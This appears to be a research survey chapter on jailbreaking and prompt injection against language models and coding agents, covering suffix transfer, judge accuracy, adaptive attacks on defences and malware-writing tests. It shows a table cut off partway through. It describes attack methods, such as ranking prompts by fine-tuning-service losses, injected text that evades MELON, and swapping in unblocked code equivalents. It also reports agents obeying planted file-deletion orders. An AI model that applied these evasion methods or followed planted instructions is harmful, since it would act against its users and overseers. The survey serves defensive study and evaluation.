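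Developers had trained all the resistant models for safety on comparisons between better and worse answers, using RLHF or a related method. Models trained only to imitate examples of good behaviour were much easier to jailbreak, even though some of them refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably. Suffixes optimised on the resistant models didn't transfer consistently either. Those optimised on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa.

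Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They drew few conclusions from either result because OpenAI might have changed its service after the original paper.

*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports nearly the opposite. Some of its 50 suffixes, each optimised on a single request to Llama-2, worked on 86% of requests to Mistral, 56% to Vicuna and 50% to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Suffixes optimised with an added loss term that suppresses refusal worked on 86% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 36% to GPT-4 and 22% to GPT-4o.

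These findings can be reconciled, because one is an average of three suffixes and the other is the best of 50. Suppose that one suffix in 20 transfers well. A sample of three will contain no good suffix 86% of the time, while a sample of 50 will contain at least one 92% of the time. Both sets of researchers could then be right that most suffixes don't transfer and a few transfer widely. Meade and colleagues claimed only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none exist. An attacker can find a good suffix by trying 50 on the target, but probably not with a single try.

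Transfer also depends on the choice of surrogate model. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes optimised on Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak than Qwen, transferred better to Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did to Llama. This suggests that optimising on the most resistant open model available improves transfer, but Meade and colleagues' failures with Llama-2 and Gemma show that it doesn't always work.

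### Tests on newer models

Transfer rates on newer closed models are mostly low. *TAO-Attack* (2026) tests TAO, the attack that penalises refusals, with a universal suffix optimised on Vicuna-7B. The suffix succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. It beat GCG on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models, but its success rates there were still low. GPT-3.5 is again the exception when Vicuna is the surrogate, as the copying explanation would predict.

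*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* covers models from 2025, although it tests prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. The researchers selected cases in which GCG text had hijacked an agent running on Qwen3-4B, then gave the same text to other models. The universal version succeeded in 47.5% of attempts on Qwen3-4B, 36.0% on Qwen3-32B and 29.6% on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It succeeded in 7.7% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, slightly more than the under 2% already noted for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

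Model family therefore mattered far more than size. A coding assistant that runs on a large hosted model is probably more exposed if the same developer has released a small open model with similar training. Given these results, a suffix copied from an open model is a weak threat to assistants that run on the leading closed models. The results provide much less evidence about attackers who can query the target and revise their text.

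### Feedback from a fine-tuning service

Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model, which may offer attackers a middle route between transfer and ordinary queries. The customer uploads example prompts with the answers they want, the provider trains a private copy, and the service reports a loss. This loss is essentially the number that GCG minimises, with the example answers as the target.

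In principle, an attacker could upload candidate prompts as training examples, each paired with a target reply, and rank them by the reported losses, so long as the training barely changed the model. The scores would come from the closed model itself, and the attacker wouldn't need to see its weights or gradients. The search would be slower and more expensive than one on an open model, and the provider could inspect the uploaded examples. The provider could also report losses less precisely, but honest customers need precise losses to tell whether their training is working.

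### Who decides that an attack worked

Every success rate so far depends on a judge to decide whether the attack worked. The keyword judge that Zou and colleagues used searches a reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and counts the attack as successful if it finds none, even if the reply is nonsense. The list also includes the word "illegal", so a complete answer that warns the user that the act is illegal counts as a failure.

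*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for automatic attacks, lists the judges that earlier papers used to decide whether an attack succeeded, including keyword rules, small classifiers, GPT-4 and people. Some of the model judges received the reply but not a description of the harmful behaviour, which makes it hard to tell whether the reply provides what the attacker wanted. The benchmark's own judge is a classifier trained on labels from GPT-4.

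*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts. The test set had 200 replies to jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless examples that resembled harmful ones.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Non-jailbreaks accepted | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| *HarmBench* classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
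| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3-70B, custom instructions | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

These errors can be carried through to a success rate. If an attack truly succeeds on a share $p$ of requests, and the judge accepts a share $f$ of the failures and misses a share $m$ of the successes, the measured rate is

$$p(1-m) + (1-p)f$$

If an attack works half the time, Llama Guard would give a success rate of 24%, Llama-3-70B 53% and the keyword rules 78%. If it works 10% of the time, the keyword rules would give 67%. These figures assume that the error rates carry over to other replies, which is doubtful, especially for the keyword rules. A third of the test examples were harmless, and keyword rules count any helpful answer to a harmless question as a successful attack. They would do better on a set made up mostly of plain refusals.

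The table is also relevant to the transfer dispute, because Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard instead of keyword rules, which they considered brittle. If Llama Guard missed as many jailbreaks in their experiments as it did in the table, some of their smaller gains are underestimates. Those misses would not have reduced substantial transfer to zero, so the results on Llama-2 and Gemma are probably sound.

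Other comparisons rank the judges differently. *LatentBreak* (2025) reports that GPT-4 was more prone to false positives than the *HarmBench* classifier. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) compared judges against 2,000 hand-labelled replies and found the *HarmBench* classifier as accurate as any open judge. Llama-3-70B matched the human labels more closely with rewritten instructions than with the *JailbreakBench* instructions. A judge's accuracy therefore depends on its model, its instructions and the replies it assesses.

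Human labels are the usual standard for judging whether a jailbreak worked, but they are expensive and annotators don't always agree. *JailbreakEval* (2024) cites a team that paid its annotators $27.50 an hour. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts gave the same label to 93.4% of 700 replies. DeepSeek-V3's labels matched one expert's on 97.1% and the other's on 94.9%, so a good model judge can match a person's labels about as often as another person can.

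When few attacks succeed, a judge can be right about most attacks overall but wrong about most of those it counts as successful. The prompt injection tests on GPT-5 used a program to check whether the agent had carried out the attacker's task, such as sending an email. A model judge agreed with the program 85.9% of the time, but only 29.4% of the attacks that the judge counted as successful had worked. Agreement was high because most attacks failed and the judge usually recognised the failures.

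### Why "did not refuse" is not "gave usable help"

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) begins with an attack that translated harmful requests into Scots Gaelic. The attack's developers had reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4, and their example showed the opening of what seemed to be instructions for making a bomb. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and read the full replies, they found mostly vague or incoherent text, and nothing that would help anyone build a bomb.

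Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, therefore scores how useful a reply is:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A judge model rates how specific and how convincing the reply is from 1 to 5, and the software rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. Ratings of 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness become 0.25 and 0.5, which average to a score of 0.375. A reply that doesn't refuse but has no content scores 0, the same as a refusal.

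Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies, covering 17 kinds of jailbreak. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overestimated the human scores by an average of 0.484, compared with 0.012 for the StrongREJECT judge and 0.013 for the *HarmBench* classifier. The keyword-matching ranking of the jailbreaks also had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to rank jailbreaks higher when people found them less useful.

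Souly and colleagues' explanation is that jailbreaks which get past safety training also tend to make the model less capable. In two experiments, rewriting requests in the style of various jailbreaks significantly reduced the model's ability to answer them. A program with a few errors may not run at all, so if an attacker disguises a request for an exploit, the model may comply but produce code that is useless. Researchers can check whether code works by running it, which they cannot do with most harmful text.

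More recent judges also split the decision into parts. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judges and finds that StrongREJECT and JADES perform best. JADES breaks a request into smaller criteria and scores each one. Accuracy fell on a set of mostly ambiguous replies that contained no refusals. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a group of model judges that looks for a refusal, decodes disguised replies and then separately scores how far the reply enables harm. Its developers calibrated the judges on 859 labelled replies from 12 systems. Nine people labelled the first 40 replies and a single reviewer labelled the rest, so the calibration depends largely on one person's judgement.

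### Many attempts at a small chance

An attack that rarely works can still be dangerous if the attacker can repeat it. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, the chance that every attempt fails is $0.99^{100} = 0.366$, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. It reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 95% after about 300.

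Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some requests are harder than others, as the Best-of-N results suggested. The following cases all have an average success rate of 1% per attempt.

| How the 1% arises | Requests jailbroken within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance on each attempt | 63% |
| Half the requests have a 2% chance, the rest none | 43% |
| One request in 100 always works, the rest never | 1% |

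Repeating the same prompt also doesn't help if the model always gives the same answer. Other departures from independence occur when the attacker or provider reacts to earlier attempts. An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts, while a provider that suspends the account after 20 suspicious requests ends the series early.

The tests on GPT-5 show how much the way success is counted matters. The researchers adapted TAP to prompt injection in two versions, one that wrote text for a specific task and one that wrote universal text. They ran each search four times and tried each result six times. The task-specific version succeeded in 4.5% of attempts and the universal version in 4.7%, but the task-specific version succeeded at least once in about 14% of cases and the universal version in 30%. If all 24 trials had been independent, with equal chances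 of success, both figures would have been about two-thirds. Instead, successes tended to repeat on the same cases, especially for the task-specific version.

A judge's errors accumulate over repeated attempts. If an attack fails 100 times on a request, a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of them, assuming its errors are independent. An attack with no real successes could therefore appear to jailbreak most requests.

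An attack on coding agents may get many attempts because many agents read the same planted file, rather than because one attacker keeps trying. If 100 agents read the file and each has an independent 1% chance of obeying it, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. However, agents that run the same model with similar instructions will tend to resist or obey together. The average is still one victim per file, but most files will probably have no victims and a few will have dozens.

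## Tests of defences against attackers who adapt

Most defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection looked strong when their developers first tested them, usually against existing attacks. An adaptive attack is one that someone designs or tunes against a particular defence, as a real attacker would after the old prompts stopped working. Several defences blocked nearly every known attack but few adaptive ones.

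### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how improbable a prompt is, and rejects prompts above a threshold. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested such filters about five weeks after GCG appeared. For a prompt $X$ of $|X|$ tokens, the filter calculates

$$-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_{0:i-1})$$

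and accepts the prompt if the result is below a threshold $T$. The researchers set $T$ to the highest value for any plain AdvBench request, so that only the added suffixes could trigger the filter.

Because the formula takes an average, a short suffix can go undetected in a long request. If 180 ordinary tokens average 3 and a 20-token suffix averages 10, the whole prompt scores only 3.7. A second version of the filter therefore scores each stretch of ten tokens separately. Both versions caught nearly every GCG prompt for five open models.

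Jain and colleagues then let the attacker adapt, by adding a term for fluency to GCG's loss:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{perplexity}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the suffixes almost always passed the filter that scores the whole prompt, but only 20% passed the ten-token version. At this setting, they were about as effective as no suffix. GCG could not find text that was both fluent and effective, so the filter worked even against an attacker who knew about it.

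But an attacker can switch to a method that produces readable prompts, such as AutoDAN, PAIR or TAP. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings* (2024) reports that the perplexity of its attack prompts overlapped with that of harmless queries. *MemPoison* (2026), which describes an attack on agents' long-term memory, found that a strict filter could not stop the attack's natural-looking text without noticeably reducing the agent's usefulness.

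The filters also reject legitimate prompts. The whole-prompt version flagged an average of 6% of ordinary instructions, and the ten-token version 9%. These rates would probably be higher for a coding assistant, because code and error logs are full of improbable strings.

### SmoothLLM

Many optimised suffixes stop working if a few of their characters change. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that randomly altering 10% of the characters in GCG suffixes could reduce the success rate on Vicuna and Llama-2 to below 1%. Their defence uses this fragility:

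1. It makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes some of the characters in each.
2. It runs the model on every copy and checks which replies are jailbroken.
3. It takes a majority vote and returns one of the replies from the winning side.

If each of $N$ copies has a probability $\alpha$ of producing a safe reply, the chance that the vote produces one is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} \alpha^{t} (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

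With six copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, voting raises the chance of a safe reply from 80% to 98%. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, voting lowers it from 30% to 26%. Voting therefore helps only when most of the altered copies fail to jailbreak the model.

Robey and colleagues report that random search and AmpleGCG almost never succeed against SmoothLLM, and that it also resists adaptive versions of GCG. A role-play prompt in ordinary English should survive SmoothLLM's character changes better than a GCG suffix does. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) accordingly describes the protection against PAIR as moderate, and says that character changes reduce performance on normal requests too much. The loss would be severe for programming, since changing one character in ten would break almost any source file.

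Researchers still use both defences to test new attacks. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) uses a perplexity filter based on GPT-2 and a version of SmoothLLM with six copies of each prompt.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published a much broader test, *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Neither SmoothLLM nor a perplexity filter was included.

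The researchers used four kinds of attack, all of which repeatedly propose a prompt, score it, select the best attempts and update the search:

- The gradient attack was GCG. They used it against only one defence, because they consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable.
- For reinforcement learning, they took an attacker model without safety training and gave it the method section of the paper that described the defence. It ran 32 sessions per test case, with five attempts in each, and training adjusted its weights according to the scores.
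- In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising earlier attempts, while a critic model scored the results from 1 to 10. Each test case allowed up to 800 queries.
- For human attacks, they held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers tested each defence only with the attacks they expected to work. The tests also used different benchmarks, so the success rates cannot be used to rank all 12 defences.

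### Defences that retrain the model

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks during training and teaches it to respond safely. It works best if the developer generates new attacks against the model as it learns. Generating an attack on an image classifier can take as few as one to five gradient computations. Jain and colleagues estimated that GCG needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as image attacks, and they called adversarial training for language models an open problem. Developers often train on a fixed collection of attacks instead.

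Circuit breakers, introduced in 2024, are a defence that acts on the model's activations. Fine-tuning disrupts the internal states that lead to harmful text, so the model can no longer continue such text coherently. This is meant to work regardless of the prompt, but the model learns it from a limited set of examples. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning attack on circuit breakers succeeded on 100% of the harmful requests they tested from *HarmBench*.

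SecAlign trains a model to ignore instructions in data. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a file that contains an order to print a certain word. The training example pairs this input with two replies, one that summarises the file and one that prints the word. Preference optimisation then makes the first reply more likely relative to the second. Against Meta's version, Meta-SecAlign, the standard attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while reading planted instructions, had a reported success rate of 2%. The search attack succeeded 96% of the time without using the model's gradients. Panfilov and colleagues' algorithms reached 100% on a simpler task, but they needed the gradients.

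StruQ, a related defence, also trains the model to separate instructions from data. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it in every case tested, usually by imitating a system prompt. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a model may judge who wrote a passage by its style more than by its role tags.

The attack on StruQ also shows why researchers need to check automatic scores. The attacker model learned to get a high score by repeating the target word many times, since language models tend to copy repeated text. Nasr and colleagues manually checked the successful attacks to exclude such cases.

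### Prompts, detectors and hidden tests

Some defences leave the model unchanged and alter its instructions. Spotlighting uses special markers to distinguish trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A third, RPO, uses gradients to find a prompt that protects against jailbreaks. It failed against reinforcement learning attacks 98% of the time and against GCG 96%.

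Detectors are separate models that look for attacks. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small classifiers trained on examples of harmless and hostile text. Google's Model Armor is a proprietary service.

MELON looks for planted instructions by running the agent twice. The second run replaces the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the planted text.

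The following results are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard template from AgentDojo, and the last column gives the median number of queries for successful searches.

| Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
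| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it in place. It is hard to make a detector stricter without such losses, because the successful attacks often looked like routine office procedures. One told the agent that company policy required it to delete a file when it changed an appointment.

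The search beat the MELON defence with text that gave the agent different instructions depending on whether it was summarising. On the open model Llama-3.3-70B, the attack succeeded 76% of the time when the search had no information about the defence and 95% when it had information about how MELON worked.

Data Sentinel, the last of the 12, also relies on a hidden test. It asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign of an attack. Its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks. The reinforcement learning attacker found text that passed this test but made the main model do a different task, with over 80% accuracy.

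Some defences helped GPT-5 Mini, the strongest model. The search succeeded 75% of the time with no added defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Protect AI's detector did not help, as the search succeeded 81% of the time with it. The search ran only once per case and its results varied considerably between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Nasr and colleagues expect that more attempts would also defeat GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

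The tests left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted data. In most of the test cases, planted text could not have changed such a plan, so the attack was bound to fail. Planning first gives stronger protection, but it suits only some tasks. A coding agent that has to find the cause of a bug usually can't decide what to do until it has read the files.

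### Where people beat the algorithms

Nasr and colleagues compared human contestants with the search attack on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one contestant succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. As a group, the contestants also needed fewer queries.

The comparison favours people in one respect, because many contestants tried each combination while the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The result supports using many different attackers more strongly than it supports choosing a typical person over an algorithm.

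Most individual submissions failed. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, the success rate was higher with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). A detector is unlikely to make an agent easier to hijack, so the difference probably reflects who took part and what they had already learned. Some combinations are listed at 0.0%, although Nasr and colleagues say contestants beat every challenge. Rounding may explain this if thousands of submissions produced only one or two successes.

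### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates a defence

A test with a fixed list $L$ shows whether any text on the list gets past the defence. An attacker can choose from the much larger set $\mathcal{X}$ of all the texts they could send. Let $s(x)$ be 1 if text $x$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Then

$$\max_{x \in L} s(x) \;\leq\; \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} s(x)$$

The fixed list can therefore only underestimate what the attacker could achieve. On GPT-5 Mini, for example, the standard AgentDojo template never succeeded, even without an added defence, but the search found working text in three-quarters of cases.

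Reusing old attacks can underestimate the risk by an especially large margin if the developer trained the defence on similar ones, because the defence may then recognise their wording without detecting what makes them work. Old attacks may also fail only because they were optimised for a different model. Generating new attacks with GCG or TAP is a better test, but still a weak one if the attacker has a small budget or ignores how the defence works.

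Adaptive evaluation assumes that the attacker knows how a defence works and has ample resources to break it. Security researchers have long made this assumption, because secrets leak and computing gets cheaper. A failed attack still doesn't prove that a defence is secure or a model is safe. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers try to break their own defences by hand and make them easy for others to test.

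Developers still publish results from fixed lists of prompts. *Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection* (Shavit, 2026) describes a detector that decodes disguised text, splits the input into overlapping pieces and checks each one. With GPT-5.2 doing the checks, it caught 98% of a set of AutoDAN-style prompts, compared with 60% for GPT-5.2 alone. It wrongly flagged 2% of harmless prompts written by a language model, and could take up to three times as long. Shavit acknowledges that the tests did not include attackers who optimise directly against the detector. The improvement over GPT-5.2 alone is useful evidence that the procedure catches known attacks, but the detection rate may fall once attackers adapt.

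### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters that block a narrow range of very dangerous requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which might permit explaining school chemistry and forbid purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes example requests and answers for each subject. The researchers then translate and rephrase these examples and put them into the style of known jailbreaks to produce training data for the classifiers.

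One classifier checks the user's input. Another estimates, after each token of the reply, how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and stops the reply if the estimate gets too high. To succeed, an optimised suffix must therefore make the model comply with an answer that the output classifier accepts. If the constitution changes, developers can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

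Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which here meant one strategy that would obtain detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded in more than 3,000 hours of attempts, though some participants obtained part of the information. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account, gives results for an improved version of the classifiers. They reduced the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. The 4.4% comes from a prepared set of attacks, so, like other fixed tests, it doesn't measure how well the classifiers resist attackers who adapt.

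A public challenge in February 2025 was a better test. In it, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a defended model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them had found a universal jailbreak, and another had found a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

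The challenge made some things easier for attackers than they would be in practice. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, although in a real product it could update them or investigate suspicious accounts.

#### The 2026 version

Anthropic later found that attackers could evade the classifiers by disguising the connection between a request and its answer. These methods also made the model less capable. One reduced Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49.0%.

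Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with an "exchange classifier" that reads the request and the reply together. It needed 50% more compute, so they added a first check that uses less. In the final system, that check is a probe that reuses activations the model has already computed. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small model.

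The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, which combines its own score $z_{\text{classifier}}$ with the probe's:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Combining the defences helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Paid testers tried to break each version, and the researchers counted a serious vulnerability whenever a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

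| System | Computing cost of the defence | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The computing requirements are relative to the older design. Anthropic says the final system uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The refusal rate of 0.05%, measured over a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, is about one refusal in 2,000 queries.

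The reduction in cost is much more certain than the improvement in security. If the final system were no better than the older design, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time, assuming that discoveries are independent. The systems tested also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty over the course of testing.

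Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours of testing. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, but only with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic still runs a bounty programme for universal jailbreaks of its deployed systems.

These results are consistent with the detector failures in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Those detectors were mostly small models looking for planted instructions, which can resemble any ordinary request. Anthropic's classifiers can also examine the answer, which has to contain dangerous information for the attack to be useful. Anthropic's testers also needed a single strategy that worked on many questions, whereas Nasr and colleagues needed only one harmful action, and their search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt.

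The classifiers' success with weapons information may not carry over to malware, because legitimate security tools often use the same code. The classifiers also aren't designed to stop prompt injection, where the harmful action may be an ordinary command run in the wrong place.

### Strong attackers and ordinary ones

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave attackers large budgets and detailed feedback. Their results show that a strong attacker can find text that defeats these defences, but they do not measure how often ordinary attackers, who may copy an old prompt and give up after two refusals, would succeed.

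The rates from the human competition also don't show how often real attacks succeed. Contestants competed for money, and the scoring rewarded short prompts, so many submissions may have been attempts to shorten a prompt that already worked. A product's developer would need records of real attacks to estimate their success rate.

A defence that strong attackers can break may still be worth using. Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors as one layer of protection, since they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks. But an ordinary attacker can copy a working prompt that an expert has published, so the attacks' low success rate could rise quickly even if the product doesn't change.

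## Experiments in which the user asks a coding assistant for malicious code

An assistant that agrees to write ransomware is no use to the attacker if the program crashes or encrypts nothing. The attack succeeds only if the assistant accepts the request and the code works:

$$p(\text{success}) = p(\text{no refusal}) \times p(\text{code works} \mid \text{no refusal})$$

Most jailbreak algorithms try to raise only the first factor. If a suffix raises it from 0.5 to 0.8 but confuses the model and lowers the second factor from 0.6 to 0.3, the success rate falls from 30% to 24%. Researchers can measure both factors by running the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, and checking what it did.

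### Three test sets and three ways of counting

RedCode, a 2024 benchmark, has two parts. RedCode-Exec contains 810 requests for risky actions, 30 for each of 27 kinds of risk. Fourteen of the kinds of risk come from earlier agent benchmarks and 13 from a public list of common software weaknesses. RedCode-Gen contains 160 Python function headings, each with a description of malware for the agent to write. The malware belongs to eight families, such as ransomware and spyware. RMCBench, also from 2024, tests whether models resist writing malicious code. In 182 of its cases, the prompt describes the program in words.

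Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RedCodeAgent*, used all three but judged success differently on each.

| Test set | Example of a request | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| RedCode-Exec | Delete a sensitive system file | A script finds that the action took place |
| RedCode-Gen | Write a piece of spyware | GPT-4o finds malicious code, even if it is incomplete |
| RMCBench | Write a program for a network attack | The reply contains no stock refusal phrase |

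Only RedCode-Exec tests whether the code works. After a request to delete a file, for example, a script checks whether the file is still in the sandbox. If the file is gone, the attack succeeded. Otherwise, the script searches the reply for refusal phrases and records either a refusal or an execution failure. On RedCode-Gen, human checkers agreed with 90.5% of the successes that GPT-4o reported, but they, like GPT-4o, read the code without running it.

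Many RedCode-Exec requests would be legitimate in some settings, since developers may delete files on their own machines. A high success rate on this set therefore shows that an agent carries out risky commands without objecting, but not that it will write malware. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) points out that a single refusal rate is hard to interpret when it combines requests to write malicious code with requests to explain it, because a model that won't write a keylogger may still explain how keyloggers work. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews thirteen sets of malicious-code prompts, some of which borrow from each other. For instance, JailbreakBench took some of its requests from AdvBench and HarmBench.

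### RedCodeAgent

In Guo and colleagues' attack, RedCodeAgent, an attacker model (GPT-4o-mini) can choose from the jailbreak methods GCG, AmpleGCG, AdvPrompter and AutoDAN. It can also use a tool that asks another model for different code with the same effect. This tool helps when an agent blocks particular commands, because another library often has an equivalent function that isn't blocked.

An attack goes as follows:

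1. RedCodeAgent retrieves the three most relevant successes from its memory of earlier attacks.
2. It sends a request to the target agent, usually starting with the plain version.
3. The evaluation program reports whether the attack worked and, if it didn't, why.
4. After a failure, the attacker model rewords the request or calls a tool, then tries again. It can take up to 35 actions.
5. After a success, it writes a short reflection and saves the whole attack to memory.

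The memory search favours short attacks on similar tasks. It gives each stored attack the score

$$S = S_{\text{scenario}} + S_{\text{description}} - 0.02L$$

where the first two terms measure similarity to the new task and $L$ is the number of steps in the stored attack. An eight-step attack with a total similarity of 1.50 scores 1.34, so it loses to a three-step attack with a similarity of 1.45, which scores 1.39.

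The targets included OpenCodeInterpreter, an agent built on a small coding model; an agent that uses ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning with actions; and MetaGPT, a framework in which several agents work together. Guo and colleagues also tested two commercial assistants, Cursor and Codeium.

| Target | Test set | Plain request succeeds | Plain request refused | RedCodeAgent succeeds | RedCodeAgent refused |
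|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeInterpreter | RedCode-Exec | 55.5% | 14.7% | 72.5% | 7.5% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | RedCode-Gen | 9.4% | 90.0% | 59.1% | 34.0% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | RMCBench | 18.7% | 81.3% | 69.8% | 30.2% |
| ReAct agent | RedCode-Exec | 56.7% | 11.4% | 75.9% | 3.0% |
| ReAct agent | RedCode-Gen | 65.6% | 34.4% | 81.5% | 2.5% |
| ReAct agent | RMCBench | 66.5% | 33.5% | 71.4% | 28.6% |
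| Cursor | RedCode-Exec | 62.6% | 7.0% | 72.7% | 4.1% |
| Codeium | RedCode-Exec | 61.0% | 5.9% | 69.9% | 4.3% |
| MetaGPT | RedCode-Exec | 25.0% | 2.5% | 45.6% | 0.1% |

Cursor and Codeium carried out about three-fifths of the plain requests, so an attacker usually didn't need a jailbreak. Guo and colleagues reused prompts from their main experiments instead of letting RedCodeAgent adapt to each product, so these results measure how well those prompts transfer. An attack that learned from each product's answers might do better. They also ran both products on basic models, "cursor-small" and Codeium's "Base Model", which may have had weaker safety training than the leading models of the time.

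MetaGPT shows why a low success rate can be misleading. It completed 25% of the plain requests but refused only 2.5%. The other 72.5% were execution failures, so a more capable version that refused as rarely would be more dangerous.

### Why an optimised jailbreak can do worse than a plain request

Guo and colleagues tested GCG, AmpleGCG, AdvPrompter and AutoDAN, each on its own, against OpenCodeInterpreter on RedCode-Exec. All four did worse than the plain request, some slightly and others by a lot. The success and refusal rates are enough to calculate how often the agent accepted a request but failed to carry it out, and how often an accepted request worked.

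| Attack | Refused | Accepted but failed | Succeeded | Accepted requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 14.7% | 29.8% | 55.5% | 65% |
| GCG | 12.8% | 32.5% | 54.7% | 63% |
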